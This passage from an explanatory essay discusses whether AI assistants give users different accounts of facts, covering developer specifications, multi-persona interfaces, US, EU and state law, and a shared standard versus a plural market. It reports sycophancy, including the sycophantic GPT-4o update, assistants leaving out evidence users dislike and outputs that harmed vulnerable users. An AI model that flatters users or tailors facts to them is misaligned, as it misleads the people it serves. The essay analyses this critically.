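It is also unclear whether an assistant's confidence may vary between users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi about the February 2025 version, lists the rule against sycophancy as one that could be overridden only explicitly, and the rule about expressing uncertainty as a default that context could change. OpenAI has since revised the document. If that classification still holds, ChatGPT may sound surer with one user than with another, and leave them with different beliefs, without breaking the rule on facts.

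The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is stricter about persuasion. It bans content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or group, and users can't lift the ban. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate. The approved answer declines to tailor its persuasion to him, but offers general arguments for the other candidate and points out issues that might interest a parent. If ChatGPT tailored persuasion to users who asked for it, anyone could get material for manipulating someone else by pretending to be that person.

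Models don't always follow their developers' written specifications. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reports that newer models do better, though part of the gain comes from judging old models by newer rules. It also notes that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes memory and custom instructions.

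Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Users can ask for harsh feedback or a one-sided essay, but Claude should never sincerely assert something it believes is false. On politics, it should by default be even-handed and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, without pretending that the evidence is balanced when it isn't. This comes closer than OpenAI's rule to keeping the facts the same for every user. However, an assistant can follow it fully and still select true studies that suit the user, unless its developer also trains and tests it for balance.

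### Showing more than one answer

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the assistant's single voice with several personas that answer side by side. In its mock-up, a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher answer the same question, and the user can adjust the number of personas and how much they differ. One model can play all of them, so a company wouldn't have to train new models. The café owner would see the studies that found job losses next to those that didn't, whichever result she had hoped for.

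Answering through several personas gives users more to read, and some will tire of it or learn to ignore the skeptic. If users pick the personas, they may choose only critics they find comfortable. If the company picks badly, several personas can sway users more than one would. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars shifted more after they heard from several AI agents than from a single one. On climate change, giving a doubter the same space as a climate scientist would make a settled question look open.

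There is little evidence on how people would use such an interface. Researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated measures or expert ratings, not by watching ordinary users over time. Related designs have had some success in education. Xi and colleagues studied 94 university students and found that those whose chatbot asked probing questions instead of giving answers got higher marks on their research projects.

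A smaller change would be to tell users when memory has shaped an answer. The software can list the saved notes given to the model, though it's hard to determine which ones affected the answer. A notice alone may not help much, since people are bad at spotting a slant toward their own views. A button that answers the same question without memory would let the café owner compare the two answers. She could also keep useful personalisation, such as an explanation that uses her own payroll, which she would lose if the company switched memory off.

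### What the law requires

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the slant is requested or disclosed. Guidance to agencies followed in December 2025. The order covers only what the government buys, but it could also affect the model the café owner uses at home, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for its federal customers.

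The order targets slants that developers impose and hide. It doesn't stop people from choosing partisan assistants, and a model that drifts toward its audience's views through feedback would probably not count as intentionally partisan.

Neutrality can also conflict with truth if buyers judge it by how answers sound. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports Andrew Hall's warning that answers people see as neutral may be wrong, and that people may see plain facts as biased. A vendor that wanted to look neutral could hedge about well-established facts.

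The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is unlikely to cover an assistant that agrees too readily with users about minimum wages. The EU's data protection law is more useful because it entitles people to see and delete the personal data a company holds about them, which should include an assistant's notes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. The equivalent for assistants would be an option to get answers that don't use memory of the user, but the rule was written for feeds and rankings.

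American states have concentrated on emotional dependence and self-harm. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot is not human where people could be misled. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", mainly because of harm to vulnerable users. None of these measures requires an assistant to give people with different politics the same account of the facts. An American law that did would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds.

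### A shared baseline or a plural market

Holding assistants to a common standard requires someone to set that standard. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that pooling feedback doesn't remove politics, because someone must still decide which groups to represent, how to combine their conflicting views and when to protect a minority's view.

Supporters of a plural market can argue that companies already make these decisions badly. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding that 89% of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had been to university. They also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences cut the variety of models' answers by about half on one measure and left the answers further from the range of opinions people hold. In another study, models simulating 277 professional philosophers produced agreement where the real philosophers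 disagree.

An answer that all assistants share can also be wrong. In the early 1990s, most economists believed that minimum wages reduced employment. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and found no loss of jobs. Economists still argue about it. If everyone had used assistants held to the consensus of 1990, they would all have heard that job losses were certain, with no rival assistant to consult if they doubted it. A single standard would also be easier for a government to control than a dozen competing products. And people who distrust mainstream assistants might accept a correction from one on their own side, as many did from the partisan fact-checkers in He's experiments.

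This is a strong case against making every assistant give the same answer, but a weaker one for leaving everything to the market. Card and Krueger changed economists' minds because they published their findings where opponents could read and attack them, and both sides had to explain what happened at the same restaurants. The café owner and her waiter don't read each other's conversations with their assistants. If each assistant leaves out the other side's evidence, both views are on the market, but neither person hears the opposing argument. Competition may not correct the assistants either, since customers who enjoy agreement and can't check the answers have little reason to switch.

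Törnberg and colleagues suggest common reference data, common evaluation standards and independent audits, none of which would require companies to exchange their users' conversations. Assistants could still differ in tone, in values and in how much weight they give to different studies, as long as each reported the main evidence against its conclusions. Companies may resist these measures because they want to protect their data and stand out from their rivals, so Törnberg and colleagues see a possible role for governments.

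Someone would still have to write the tests. A test that rewarded a single answer on minimum wages could repeat the mistake of 1990, so it would be safer to score whether an assistant reports the strongest findings on each side. But the same scoring would reward false balance on climate change, so whoever runs the tests has to decide which questions to score each way.
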